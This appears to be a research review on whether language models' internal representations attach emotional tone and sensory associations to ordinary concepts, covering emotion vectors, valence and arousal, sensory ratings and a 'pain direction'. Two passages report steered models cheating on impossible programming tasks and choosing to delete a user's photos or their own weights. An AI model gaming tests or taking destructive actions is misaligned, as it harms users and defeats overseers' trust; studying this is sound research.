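The list of 171 words extends somewhat beyond emotions, since "sleepy", "tired", "sluggish" and "worn out" describe the body at least as much as the mood. In Hollowell's replication, the "sleepy" vector was 3.82 standard deviations more active on the stories used to produce it than on ordinary text, against a median of 2.08 for all the vectors. A vector should be active on those stories, so this is a modest test, but "sleepy" did better on it than most emotions. Having a vector for sleepiness doesn't show that the model's concept of a bed or a night shift includes sleepiness. Testing that would require measuring the vector on sentences about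 beds in which nobody is tired.

### A cup of tea and a dose of Tylenol

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 short messages to the assistant, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the message for "calm", someone is sitting with a cup of tea, watching the rain, and asks for a book that suits a quiet afternoon. In the one for "sad", a dog has died after fourteen years. The team measured the cosine similarity between each emotion vector and the model's activity at the colon just before the assistant's reply. The similarity was generally higher for the intended emotion's vector than for the others.

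That colon comes just before the model's answer. On a different set of messages, readings at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply much better than readings at the end of the user's message ($r = 0.87$ against 0.59). All 12 scenes also activated the "loving" vector, which the team links to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. The "calm" reading after the message about tea therefore probably reflects the coming answer at least as much as the message itself.

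Hollowell could not reproduce this result under his strict test. In Gemma, the intended emotion did not have the highest reading for any of the 12 scenes. Some vectors gave high or low readings regardless of the text. After he subtracted each vector's average over the scenes, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 for every scene. He adopted this scoring method only after the first one failed, so he treats the result as a clue, not a finding. He also measured at the last token of the user's message, where Claude's readings were less informative too.

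The test with Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, is more convincing because almost all the words stay the same. In one version, the user has taken Tylenol for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that as the stated dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

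In another version, a cheerful user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams says the pain has gone and asks for more. The two messages differ by one digit, and early layers show no systematic difference at that digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, especially at the colon before the reply. Since the user is equally cheerful in both messages, the difference must come from how the model processes the dose, not from the user's mood.

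To see what this implies for the three views, split the fear reading into an amount $a$ that the word "Tylenol" always contributes and an amount $b(x)$ that depends on the dose $x$. The difference between the two messages is

$$[a + b(8000)] - [a + b(1000)] = b(8000) - b(1000).$$

The test is good evidence that the model computes an emotional association from context, as one would expect if associations are separate features linked by computation. It provides no evidence about whether the Tylenol direction also contains a little fear of its own, because any such fixed part cancels out.

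### Word tone in early layers, context in later ones

Other messages support the same division between layers. In two versions of one message, a user writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" in their marriage, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers differ mainly at "hard" and "good", while late layers keep the difference through the sentence about the party, and the "happy" vector is much more active before the reply in the "good" version. Similarly, an emotion's vector in early layers is about as active when someone is described as not feeling the emotion as when they are described as feeling it, but in late layers its activity drops almost to zero for the negated version.

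Early layers therefore represent the tone of words more or less regardless of context, and later layers represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. If the word "tea" has a calm tone of its own, it should be easiest to find in the early layers. Most of the results on Claude come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The model also has more than one direction for each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues used the dialogues to build one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's. The two vectors for the same emotion are nearly at right angles, although both sets have much the same pattern of similarities among emotions. The results were the same whether the speaker was a human, the assistant or a character with an ordinary name. A cosine near zero between the vector for a concept such as lemon and one "happy" vector therefore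 does not rule out an overlap with another "happy" vector.

### Valence and arousal in four models

Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal components analysis to the 171 vectors. The first component explained 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15 per cent and ran from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones. Across the 45 emotions with published human ratings, the first component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66. These two axes resemble the evaluation and activity factors that Osgood found for words in general.

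Researchers have since repeated the analysis on open models. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used Gemma 4 E4B from Google and Apertus 8B, a model with published training data. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and both models then read both sets. Together with Hollowell's replication, this gives six combinations of reader and author, with the following correlations with human ratings:

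| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus 8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus 8B | Apertus 8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The last four rows give the best layer for each combination, and van der Ben and colleagues used a different set of human ratings, so small differences between the rows mean little. Even with the same 45 emotions, the 95 per cent interval around Hollowell's 0.72 is 0.54 to 0.85, which includes the original figure.

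Valence is the main axis in every case. Arousal depends heavily on who wrote the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity and in physiological signs of arousal. If they are right, the arousal axis consists partly of bodily signs, such as racing hearts and shaking hands, that some authors include and others leave out. It would then be hard to separate the feeling from those signs.

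Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated either, despite his figure of 0.67. Arousal appears as the second component only in later layers and only when he includes all 171 emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the geometry surprising, since even simple word vectors might show it. Hollowell tested this by averaging Gemma's input word vectors, before processing by any layer, over the same stories. The first component of the resulting emotion vectors correlated with pleasantness at 0.48. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.99 two thirds of the way through the model. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.18. With 45 emotions, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{44} \approx 0.15$, so this correlation could be due to chance.

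The words in the stories alone can therefore explain much of the valence geometry. This makes the geometry weaker evidence that the model has worked out how the characters feel. But it helps answer whether concepts carry a pleasant or unpleasant tone, because it suggests that the tone is already stored with the words. Kozlowski and colleagues found the same for their axes between opposites. Arousal, by contrast, seems to require computation in the later layers.

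The models also differ in where valence shows up. In Gemma 4 E4B, valence dominates the first component at layer 16 of 42 but has almost vanished from it by layer 18. The overall pattern of similarities between emotions changes little between those layers, so the model probably still encodes valence along other directions. In Apertus, valence is nearly absent until halfway through the model and strong by layer 21 of 32. A search at only one layer could therefore miss the pleasantness of lemons even if the model encodes it.

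### A V-shaped map of emotions

If very pleasant and very unpleasant states are both intense, a map of emotions by valence and arousal should look like a V, with neutral states at the bottom. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found roughly this shape in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They asked the models to name the emotion in comments from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments that people have labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe on the model's activity to distinguish the two, and used its accuracy as the distance between them. The resulting maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than shuffled maps did in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

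A simple model shows why the shape matters. Suppose that arousal grows with the square of valence, $A = V^2$, and that pleasant and unpleasant emotions are equally common and equally strong, so that the distribution of $V$ is symmetric around zero. Then

$$\text{cov}(V, A) = E[V^3] - E[V]\,E[V^2] = 0.$$

Arousal depends entirely on valence here, but the two have no linear correlation across the pleasant and unpleasant emotions. A linear probe could therefore find arousal only if the model also represented intensity along a separate direction.

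The effect is small. Choi and Weber call the nonlinearity modest and say that linear methods still approximate the structure well. Hollowell found a correlation of only 0.24 in Gemma 2 27B between an emotion's distance from neutral on the valence axis and its position on the second component.

Choi and Weber kept only the comments that the models labelled correctly, about 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral. This selection probably favours comments whose emotion is obvious. The prompt also asks for the emotion, so the study shows how a model labels emotions when asked to.

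### Preferences among activities

To study preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities that were not about emotions as such. They had Sonnet 4.5 choose between the activities in every possible pair, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. From the answers, they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the type of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

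The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of its emotion vectors on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" vector's activation correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. A phrase about spreadsheets contains no emotion words, so this is evidence that a model can attach some pleasant or unpleasant tone to unemotional content.

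To test whether the tone affects the choices, they added a vector at the words of half of the activities, with half the usual length of the residual stream. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that is $\Delta$ points ahead of another wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

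Steering with the "blissful" vector would raise an activity's chance of winning against an equally preferred one from 50 to 77 per cent, while steering with "hostile" would lower it to 15 per cent. Across the 35 vectors tested, those whose activation had correlated more strongly with preference also had larger steering effects in the same direction ($r = 0.85$). A general disturbance from steering would not produce this pattern.

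This is less close to the lemon question than it seems, for two reasons. Asking how the model would feel about an activity invites an evaluation, which the model might not make when it reads about spreadsheets in passing. The activities also range from earning trust to defrauding pensioners, so the correlation could come mainly from the difference between good and bad deeds. Testing whether "blissful" still predicts preference among only the neutral activities would be more informative.

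Han and colleagues (2026), whom Hollowell cites, derived a direction from rewards in a reinforcement learning environment they had built. This direction aligned closely with the valence axis of emotion vectors made by the story method ($R^2 = 0.948$), which suggests that the valence axis extends beyond emotional text.

Emotion vectors can also affect a model's behaviour without making its text visibly emotional. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, steering Sonnet 4.5 with "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent at the most negative strength to about 70 per cent at the most positive. In one steered example, the model's written reasoning shows no clear sign of emotion. This fits the suggestion that models can use emotional information they omit from their lists of properties, though here the researchers added that information themselves by steering.

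### From calm to tea, or from tea to calm

The story method starts with an emotion and looks for situations in which its vector is active. Its results don't settle whether the feature for an object, such as a lemon, carries an emotion, and the scene with tea and rain shows why.

The scene contains many things besides tea, and all of them contribute to the reading of the "calm" vector. Rain, sitting still, books and the word "quiet" may contribute more than the tea does, and one scene isn't enough to separate their effects. It would be useful to compare this scene with one where a person stands in the same rain with the same tea after missing the last bus.

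Tea might also have got into the "calm" vector from the stories. The prompt asked for emotions to come across through the surroundings, and a writer who needs a calm scene could easily reach for tea and rain. Suppose the model keeps tea and calm on directions $t$ and $c$ of length 1, at right angles to each other, but the stories produce the vector $v_{\text{calm}} = c + 0.2t$. Its cosine with the tea direction is

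$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.20,$$

even though the model's tea direction contains no calm at all. If one instead built a tea vector from texts in which people relax over tea and got $t + 0.2c$, its cosine with $c$ would also be 0.20. A positive cosine is therefore the same whether the overlap comes from the emotion's texts, from the object's texts or from the model itself. The Tylenol test avoids the problem, because the same objects appear in both messages.

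High activity at a particular word can mislead too. Hollowell found the token in his documents on which each vector was most active. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Many of the numbers came from the placeholders that replace people's names in a set of chat logs. Of the 3,420 strongest passages, 148 contained the emotion word itself, and activity peaked on that word in only nine of those 148. The passages as a whole were usually about the right emotion, but a patent for a combustion engine was among the strongest for both "desperate" and "surprised".

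Part of this is an artefact, since random directions peaked on such tokens even more often than the emotion vectors did (66 per cent of the time against 51.5). Another part may come from how models represent sentiment. Hollowell cites Tigges and colleagues (2023), who found that models partly summarise the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names. If models also do this at ordinary nouns, a pleasant reading at the word "tea" might represent the mood of the sentence so far, and measuring the response to "tea" itself would require emotionally neutral sentences.

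### From ordinary words to valence

The studies by van der Ben and colleagues and by Choi and Weber compare emotions only with one another, as do most of Hollowell's results. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also tests ordinary words, as the question about lemons requires.

Researchers built a vector for each of the 27 emotions in the GoEmotions dataset by subtracting the model's average activity on neutral comments from its average activity on comments with that emotion. They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. For each of the two ratings, they then found the combination of the vectors' principal components that best reproduced it, which gave a valence axis and an arousal axis. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the fitted values and the model's ratings was 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

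These numbers alone are not strong evidence, because there are only 27 emotions to fit. Ordinary regression on, say, ten components would fit 27 random ratings with an expected $R^2$ of $10/26 \approx 0.38$, or a correlation of about 0.62. Sun and colleagues used a form of regression that limits such overfitting, but a better test uses words left out of the fit.

They took 44,728 English words that people had rated for pleasantness and intensity, most of which don't name emotions. For each word, they measured the position of the model's activity at the last token along the valence and arousal axes. The valence positions correlated with people's ratings at 0.71, and the arousal positions at 0.23. The valence axis, though learned from emotional comments, therefore accounts for about half of the variation in how pleasant people find words in general, while the arousal axis, learned from the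 same kind of text, accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how intense they find them.

This is the best evidence here that ordinary words carry a pleasant or unpleasant tone inside a model. The highest correlations came from layers 6 and 7, early in the network, where Sofroniew and colleagues found a tone that words carry regardless of context. The weak result for arousal agrees with Hollowell's finding that arousal is nearly absent from Gemma's input vectors. Sun and colleagues explain that intensity depends on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply. For example, the word "knife" alone doesn't indicate whether the knife is in a drawer or at someone's throat.

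The figure for valence probably overstates how well the axis would rank things like lemons, onions and tea. The 44,728 words must include many that are plainly good or bad, and these stretch the range. If the ratings of foods have only half the spread, the earlier formula for a narrower range reduces a correlation of 0.71 to

$$\frac{0.71 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.71^2 + 0.71^2 \times 0.5^2}} \approx 0.45,$$

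with no loss of accuracy on any single word. Nor does a correlation over thousands of words establish the tone of a particular one.

Sun and colleagues also steered the model along the axes while it continued neutral stories and answered factual questions. At the highest strength, steering toward the positive end of the valence axis raised the text's rated pleasantness by 0.75 on a five-point scale, and steering toward the negative end lowered it by 0.73. The positive direction also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering along the arousal axis did (0.50), although the two axes are at right angles. Very pleasant text tends to be more intense, as in the V-shaped map, so the model's later computation may add intensity along with pleasantness.

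Like the word vectors of Kozlowski and Boutyline, these measurements use a word's whole activity. If "lemon" lies slightly towards the pleasant end, the lemon feature itself may point that way, or a separate feature for pleasant things may be active alongside it. SAEs could help to distinguish these explanations. Wu and colleagues used them to extract emotion features, and Sofroniew and colleagues report that the resulting space is organised by valence and arousal and predicts people's ratings of words in different languages. This is evidence about features, but only features for emotions. One would also have to switch off the emotion features that are active on "lemon" and check whether the rest of the word's activity still lies towards the pleasant end.

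## Evidence on sensations

People associate a lemon with its colour and taste as well as with pleasantness. Researchers have tested language models for such sensory associations mainly by asking the models to rate words. A few recent studies look for them in the models' internal activity.

### Ratings sense by sense

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on the same scales as people. Seven of the scales, including valence and imageability (how easy a thing is to imagine), came from the Glasgow Norms. The other eleven were the Lancaster scales for the senses and actions. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google, are now old.

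The models' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.5 on most of the Glasgow scales, but the correlations were significantly lower on the Lancaster scales. The team also tested whether a model agrees with a person less than another person does. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 combinations of model and Glasgow scale, but this was true of only 4 of 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions.

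All six of those Lancaster cases come from GPT-4. For sight and touch, it agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with one another. The paper's title therefore fits the other three models better than it fits GPT-4.

Ratings on single scales can miss how words relate to one another. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people find pasta more similar to noodles. RSA captures such relations by comparing distances. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the ratings of words $i$ and $j$ on a whole group of scales, then

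$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d_{ij}^{\text{model}},\; d_{ij}^{\text{human}}\big),$$

where the correlation uses ranks and runs over all pairs of words. For the two GPT models, it averaged about 0.4 on the Glasgow scales, 0.4 on the senses and 0.2 on actions. For the two Google models, the averages were about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. By this measure, the GPT models' sensory ratings lagged behind the Glasgow ones by only 0.02, and the clear gap was in movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often in text, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

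GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. If images helped, the improvement should be largest on scales that correlate strongly with the vision scale in people's ratings, such as imageability (0.69), and smallest on scales that do not, such as taste (0.01). Across the 18 scales, the correlation with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that images caused the improvement.

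A closer comparison comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*. They used 3,611 of the Lancaster words and added GPT-4o, which is probably about as large as GPT-4 and takes audio and video as well as images. The last column gives the agreement between two groups of ten people:

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
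|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Inside the body | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o takes more kinds of input than GPT-4, but its ratings for sight matched people's much less closely. More kinds of sensory input evidently don't guarantee more humanlike ratings.

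The two larger models' apparent match with people on taste and smell overstates how good they are. The last column compares the average ratings of two groups of ten people, while the models' ratings are compared with the average of the whole panel, which is less noisy. With about 20 people per word, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the full taste average a reliability of $2 \times 0.474 / 1.474 \approx 0.64$. A model that perfectly predicted the average rating of people in general would then correlate with the panel at about $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$, well above GPT-4's 0.47.

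The models' errors on single words can be large. People rated "teatime" 2.67 out of 5 for taste and 1.29 for touch, while GPT-4o rated it 4.4 and 2.9. Lee and colleagues found that the models generally rated words as involving more senses, and more strongly, than people did.

Newer models are better at rating sensory properties, at least on the norms that Chlapanis and colleagues used. On those norms, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated sensory properties well but self-motion poorly. The best models may therefore have mostly closed the gap in sensory ratings, but the gap in movement ratings remains.

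### Training on people's ratings

A low score could mean that a model lacks the information or that it has the information but can't turn it into a rating. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on people's ratings of English or Dutch words and tested it on separate sets of words.

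Before this training, the model's RSA correlation with people was 0.19 on the English test words. It rose to 0.72 after training on English ratings and to 0.58 after training on Dutch ones. On the Dutch test words, it rose from 0.13 to 0.72 after training on Dutch ratings and to 0.64 after training on English ones.

Training on people's ratings of some words can teach a model to turn what it has already learned about other words into a number, but not what people think of those other words. The size of the improvement therefore suggests that much of the information was already in the model. The correlation before fine-tuning also depended on the details of the test. For GPT-4o-mini's ratings of sight, it was −0.08 here, but Lee and colleagues had found 0.33 for the same model with other words and prompts.

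The Dutch training covered only the senses, but it also raised the RSA correlation for actions from 0.11 to 0.35. Correlations between the sensory and action scales may explain this. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for Mandarin, ratings of hearing correlate with those for the mouth and throat at 0.54, and ratings of touch with those for the hand and arm at 0.48. A model that has learned to rate touch well can therefore partly predict the hand and arm ratings.

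Training the model on sensory questions and answers improved its ratings much less than training it on ratings did. This fits the earlier distinction between information a model has and information it uses in a given task. The study examined only the model's ratings, so it does not show what changed in its internal activity.

### Sensory ratings from word vectors

If text records how people experience things, a simple model should be able to predict a word's sensory ratings from its vector. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict all eleven Lancaster ratings from the vectors of 34,110 words and phrases. The vectors came from three older language models, Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT.

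On words left out of training, the average squared error was 0.016 or 0.017 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. On the original scale of 0 to 5, the typical error fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. The vectors therefore explain roughly 40 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

The errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that text captures taste and smell well, but the errors for these two senses are low partly because most words have hardly any taste or smell, so their ratings vary less. Among the words that Lee and colleagues used, the standard deviation of people's ratings is 0.82 for taste and 1.05 for hearing. Always guessing the average would therefore give a squared error of $(0.82/5)^2 \approx 0.027$ for taste and $(1.05/5)^2 \approx 0.044$ for hearing.

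Chen and colleagues found the opposite order when they used rank correlations. They fitted a linear predictor for each scale to word vectors trained on Chinese text and tested it on held-out words. Correlations between the predicted ratings and people's ratings averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. The predicted ratings also reproduced part of the overall arrangement of words, with an RSA correlation of 0.54.

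Rank correlations can also mislead here, because more than 80 per cent of the Chinese words scored below 1 for taste, and the order among such words is probably mostly noise. A predictor can therefore separate foods from everything else and still get a low rank correlation. For "breakfast", the predicted ratings were 3.0 for taste and 2.3 for smell, while people gave 4.5 and 3.9. The predictions are too low, but the word's vector still places it clearly among things that people taste. The ranking of the senses thus depends on the measure, and I wouldn't conclude from either study that text records taste better or worse than sight.

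Like other probes, these predictors don't show that a network uses the information. But the vectors come from text alone, so the information can't have come from photographs.

### Made-up words

Gupta and colleagues also tested their predictor on invented words, such as "crilollering", which it rated as strongly auditory. They asked 281 students to choose the three of seven invented words that best fitted a given sense or part of the body. The students' choices correlated with the predicted ratings for six of the eleven scales, including sensation inside the body (0.73), hearing (0.69), sight (0.56) and taste (0.54). The correlations for smell and touch were not significant.

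This may look like sound symbolism, in which the sound of a word suggests its meaning, as "gl-" does in "glitter" and "gleam". Indeed, the letter groups for which students chose a word for bodily sensation also tended to get high predicted ratings. The correlation was 0.63, but with only 13 letter groups, the 95 per cent interval was about 0.12 to 0.88. There was no significant relation for hearing.

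Familiar endings could explain the result better than sound. The letter groups linked to sensation inside the body include "tion", and the invented words rated high for it include "caeduseousness". English words with such endings are often abstract nouns, including many for emotions, and people tend to rate emotion words high for sensation inside the body. Similarly, "crilollering" looks like "whispering" or "chattering", which describe sounds. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so a familiar ending can bring associations from real words. Testing sound symbolism would require invented words without familiar endings.

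### Colours, tones and tastes

People can see a natural order in colours without using words, and research suggests that language models can learn this order from text alone. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the arrangement of colour words inside language models partly matches human colour perception. Marjieh and colleagues (2023) recovered the colour wheel and a spiral of musical pitch from models' answers about how similar colours or pitches are.

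Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, followed such arrangements through the layers of four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used short prompts about colours, tones, tastes and emotions, and recorded the activity at the last token in every layer. For each pair of items $i$ and $j$ with activity $h_i$ and $h_j$, they computed

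$$d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

and compared these distances with human judgments of similarity by RSA. They also drew maps on which similar items lie close together.

The maps at the best layers look much like the human ones. Colours form a ring, tones form an arc from low to high, and emotions vary by valence and arousal. Agreement with the human maps is weak in early layers, peaks in intermediate ones and then declines, though for emotion it stays fairly stable. Singh and Chopra present the RSA values only as curves over the layers. The values for taste are lower and noisier than for the other three, although its map looks right overall.

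The prompts could produce much of this by themselves. One of them reads "The description of color given as #9B081A", where the code gives the amounts of red, green and blue as three two-digit numbers in base 16. Each amount runs from 0 to 255. Suppose a model represents nothing but these three numbers. Pure red is then (255, 0, 0), yellow (255, 255, 0), green (0, 255, 0) and cyan (0, 255, 255), and the distances from red are

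$$\text{yellow: } 255, \qquad \text{green: } 255\sqrt{2} \approx 361, \qquad \text{cyan: } 255\sqrt{3} \approx 442.$$

The sequence continues through blue and magenta back to red, so the six colours form a ring in the order of the colour wheel. Arithmetic on the codes is enough to produce this ring, without any information about how colours look.

The prompts for tones name a frequency, such as 261.63 Hz, and sorting numbers by size would also produce an arc. Placing notes an octave apart close together would be better evidence of human-like hearing, because people hear 261.63 Hz and 523.25 Hz as the same note at different heights, although the numbers share few digits. The spiral that Marjieh and colleagues found has this property, which an arc does not necessarily have. The prompts for taste include mixtures such as "Quinine-Sugar", which could lie between bitter and sweet simply because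 the prompt names both substances.

This explanation can account for the ring being weak in early layers, since the last token holds only the end of the code and attention has to bring in the other digits first. An arrangement of plain numbers could also fade in the last layers, where the model prepares the next word, which may well be the same for every colour. Singh and Chopra describe no control for similar codes or frequencies. One could put the same codes into a sentence about serial numbers and see whether the ring remains. Colour names would also avoid the problem, since "red" and "orange" contain no digits.

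The models in the same study may also link sensations to feelings. When they continued the prompts, they described a light blue as "calm, serene" and a tone of 261.63 Hz (middle C) as evoking calmness and serenity. They linked 554.37 Hz with joy and 783.99 Hz with excitement and energy. The prompts for colours and tones did not mention emotions.

The models also linked feelings to the body, describing an afraid person as having tense muscles, shallow breathing and a pounding heart. These few examples of the models' writing were chosen to illustrate the prompts, so they don't show how regular the links are or whether a feature for light blue is involved. Measuring the "calm" vector on colour codes in the middle layers would be a more direct test.

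### Cues to see and hear

A model might also retrieve sensory information only when the text requires it. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions of images and sounds to Qwen3 models trained only on text. Some prompts asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, some asked it to imagine hearing it, and some did neither. The model then continued each prompt for 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its activity over these tokens and all layers.

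They compared the result with two models that had never learned from text, one trained on images and one on sounds. For each caption $i$, they found the $k$ captions with the most similar activity, $N_k(i)$, and the $k$ captions whose images or sounds were most similar according to the other model, $N'_k(i)$. The agreement over $n$ captions is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

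The cue to see brought the largest Qwen3 model closer to the image model and further from the sound model, and the cue to hear did the reverse. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a dish of fried rice in an omelette, the model without a cue wrote about where the dish comes from, and the closest captions included ones about a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the closest captions were for other foods.

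The agreement dropped when Wang and colleagues had sensory words in the continuations replaced with neutral ones. Adding random visual words to captions also lowered it, so the details have to fit the scene.

The most informative result about features is negative. When the researchers measured the activity on the prompt itself, before the model had written anything, the cues lowered the agreement. The cues improved agreement only once the model had written a description that it could then read. This fits the view that the model links separate pieces of information by computation better than the view that the concept's own direction contains them all. However, the similarity measure depends on everything in a caption, so it could easily miss a small amount of colour or taste in one direction.

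### Smell and taste

Models can answer many questions about smell, but they probably rely largely on chemicals' names. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri and Minsky, 2026) contains 1,010 questions on matters such as how intense or pleasant an odour is. The best of 21 model configurations answered 64.4 per cent correctly. Every question about a chemical can use either its name or a notation for its molecular structure. Scores were 2.4 to 18.9 percentage points higher with names.

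Makri and Minsky take this as a sign that the models rely mostly on associations between words. Someone can guess the smell of vanillin from its name without knowing any chemistry. The finding supports part of the sceptical view, since a model that had worked out smells from molecular structure should need the name less. It has little bearing on lemons, though, because people don't know the smell of a lemon from its chemistry either.

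*Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* (2026) compares the senses by having a language model describe the smell, taste, appearance, texture and colour of things that give off odours. It also compares these descriptions with the molecules in the odour mixtures. The arrangements based on smell and taste descriptions were closely related, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for noise. People's ratings of smell and taste in the Mandarin norms also correlate at 0.81. The two correlations measure different things, but both suggest that a lemon's smell will be hard to separate from its taste inside a model.

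In the study's control, vectors for the objects' names alone, with no question about any sense, matched the composition of the mixtures about as well as the descriptions of smell and taste did. Knowing which object it is can therefore be enough to produce a match with chemistry. The sensory descriptions did better than the names when compared with an independent set of odour data, so they seem to contain something beyond the object's identity.

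### Pain and the body

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain from inside 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They use "pain" broadly. Of their five sets of pain sentences, one is about physical pain, and the others are about grief, humiliation, acting against one's values, and confusion or failure. The five control sets include fear and painless bodily sensations, such as sunlight on the skin. They made the direction, a concept vector, by subtracting the controls from the pain sentences, and cleaned it in the same way as the emotion vectors.

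On held-out sentences in natural language, a pain sentence scored higher on the pain direction than a control sentence 91 to 100 per cent of the time. The direction promotes "hurt", "shame", "guilt" and "worthless" along with "pain" in several languages. When Tagliabue and colleagues added it to the residual stream, the models wrote about worthlessness and failure rather than the body. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found no words for physical pain in 160 completions written under the pain direction and several comparison directions. At a typical strength of the pain direction, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed", though in five of the nine the words came from lists of answers that the model made up.

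One might conclude that models associate pain with bad feelings but hardly with the body. However, the method itself removes much of the body. Suppose that sentences about physical pain and sentences about harmless sensations both contain the same amount $\beta$ of a bodily direction $b$, and the other eight sets contain none. The bodily part of the pain direction is then

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\beta b - \tfrac{1}{5}\beta b = 0,$$

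even if the model's representation of physical pain is full of bodily sensation. The result also depends on the sentences. A second version of the direction, built from sentences with a fixed template, promotes "burning" and "excruciating". Subtracting harmless sensations from physical pain alone would show more clearly what a model represents about pain that hurts.

Sentences about numbness, which describe an injury but state that the person feels no pain, bear more directly on the question about associations. In every model, they scored lower on the pain direction than sentences about felt pain, but higher than all the other controls. The word "pain" was also about 50 times more probable as a continuation of these sentences than of ordinary control sentences. Describing an injury thus seems to evoke the concept of pain to some degree even when the text rules pain out, much as mentioning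 a lemon might evoke some sourness.

But a sentence that denies pain may well contain the word "pain", and earlier layers often encode a word's tone even when it is negated. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the model may not yet have fully processed the negation at the final token. Describing the same injuries without mentioning pain would separate the two explanations.

The pain direction also affects behaviour. Steered and fine-tuned Qwen models chose buttons that deleted a user's photos or the model's own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent without steering. Ferrara then asked steered models whether anything had changed. The largest model he tested never named pain in 2,880 steered trials, although a probe of its activity could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly. A model's failure to report a sensation is therefore poor evidence that its activity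 contains no information about that sensation, but these results do not show whether a model feels pain.

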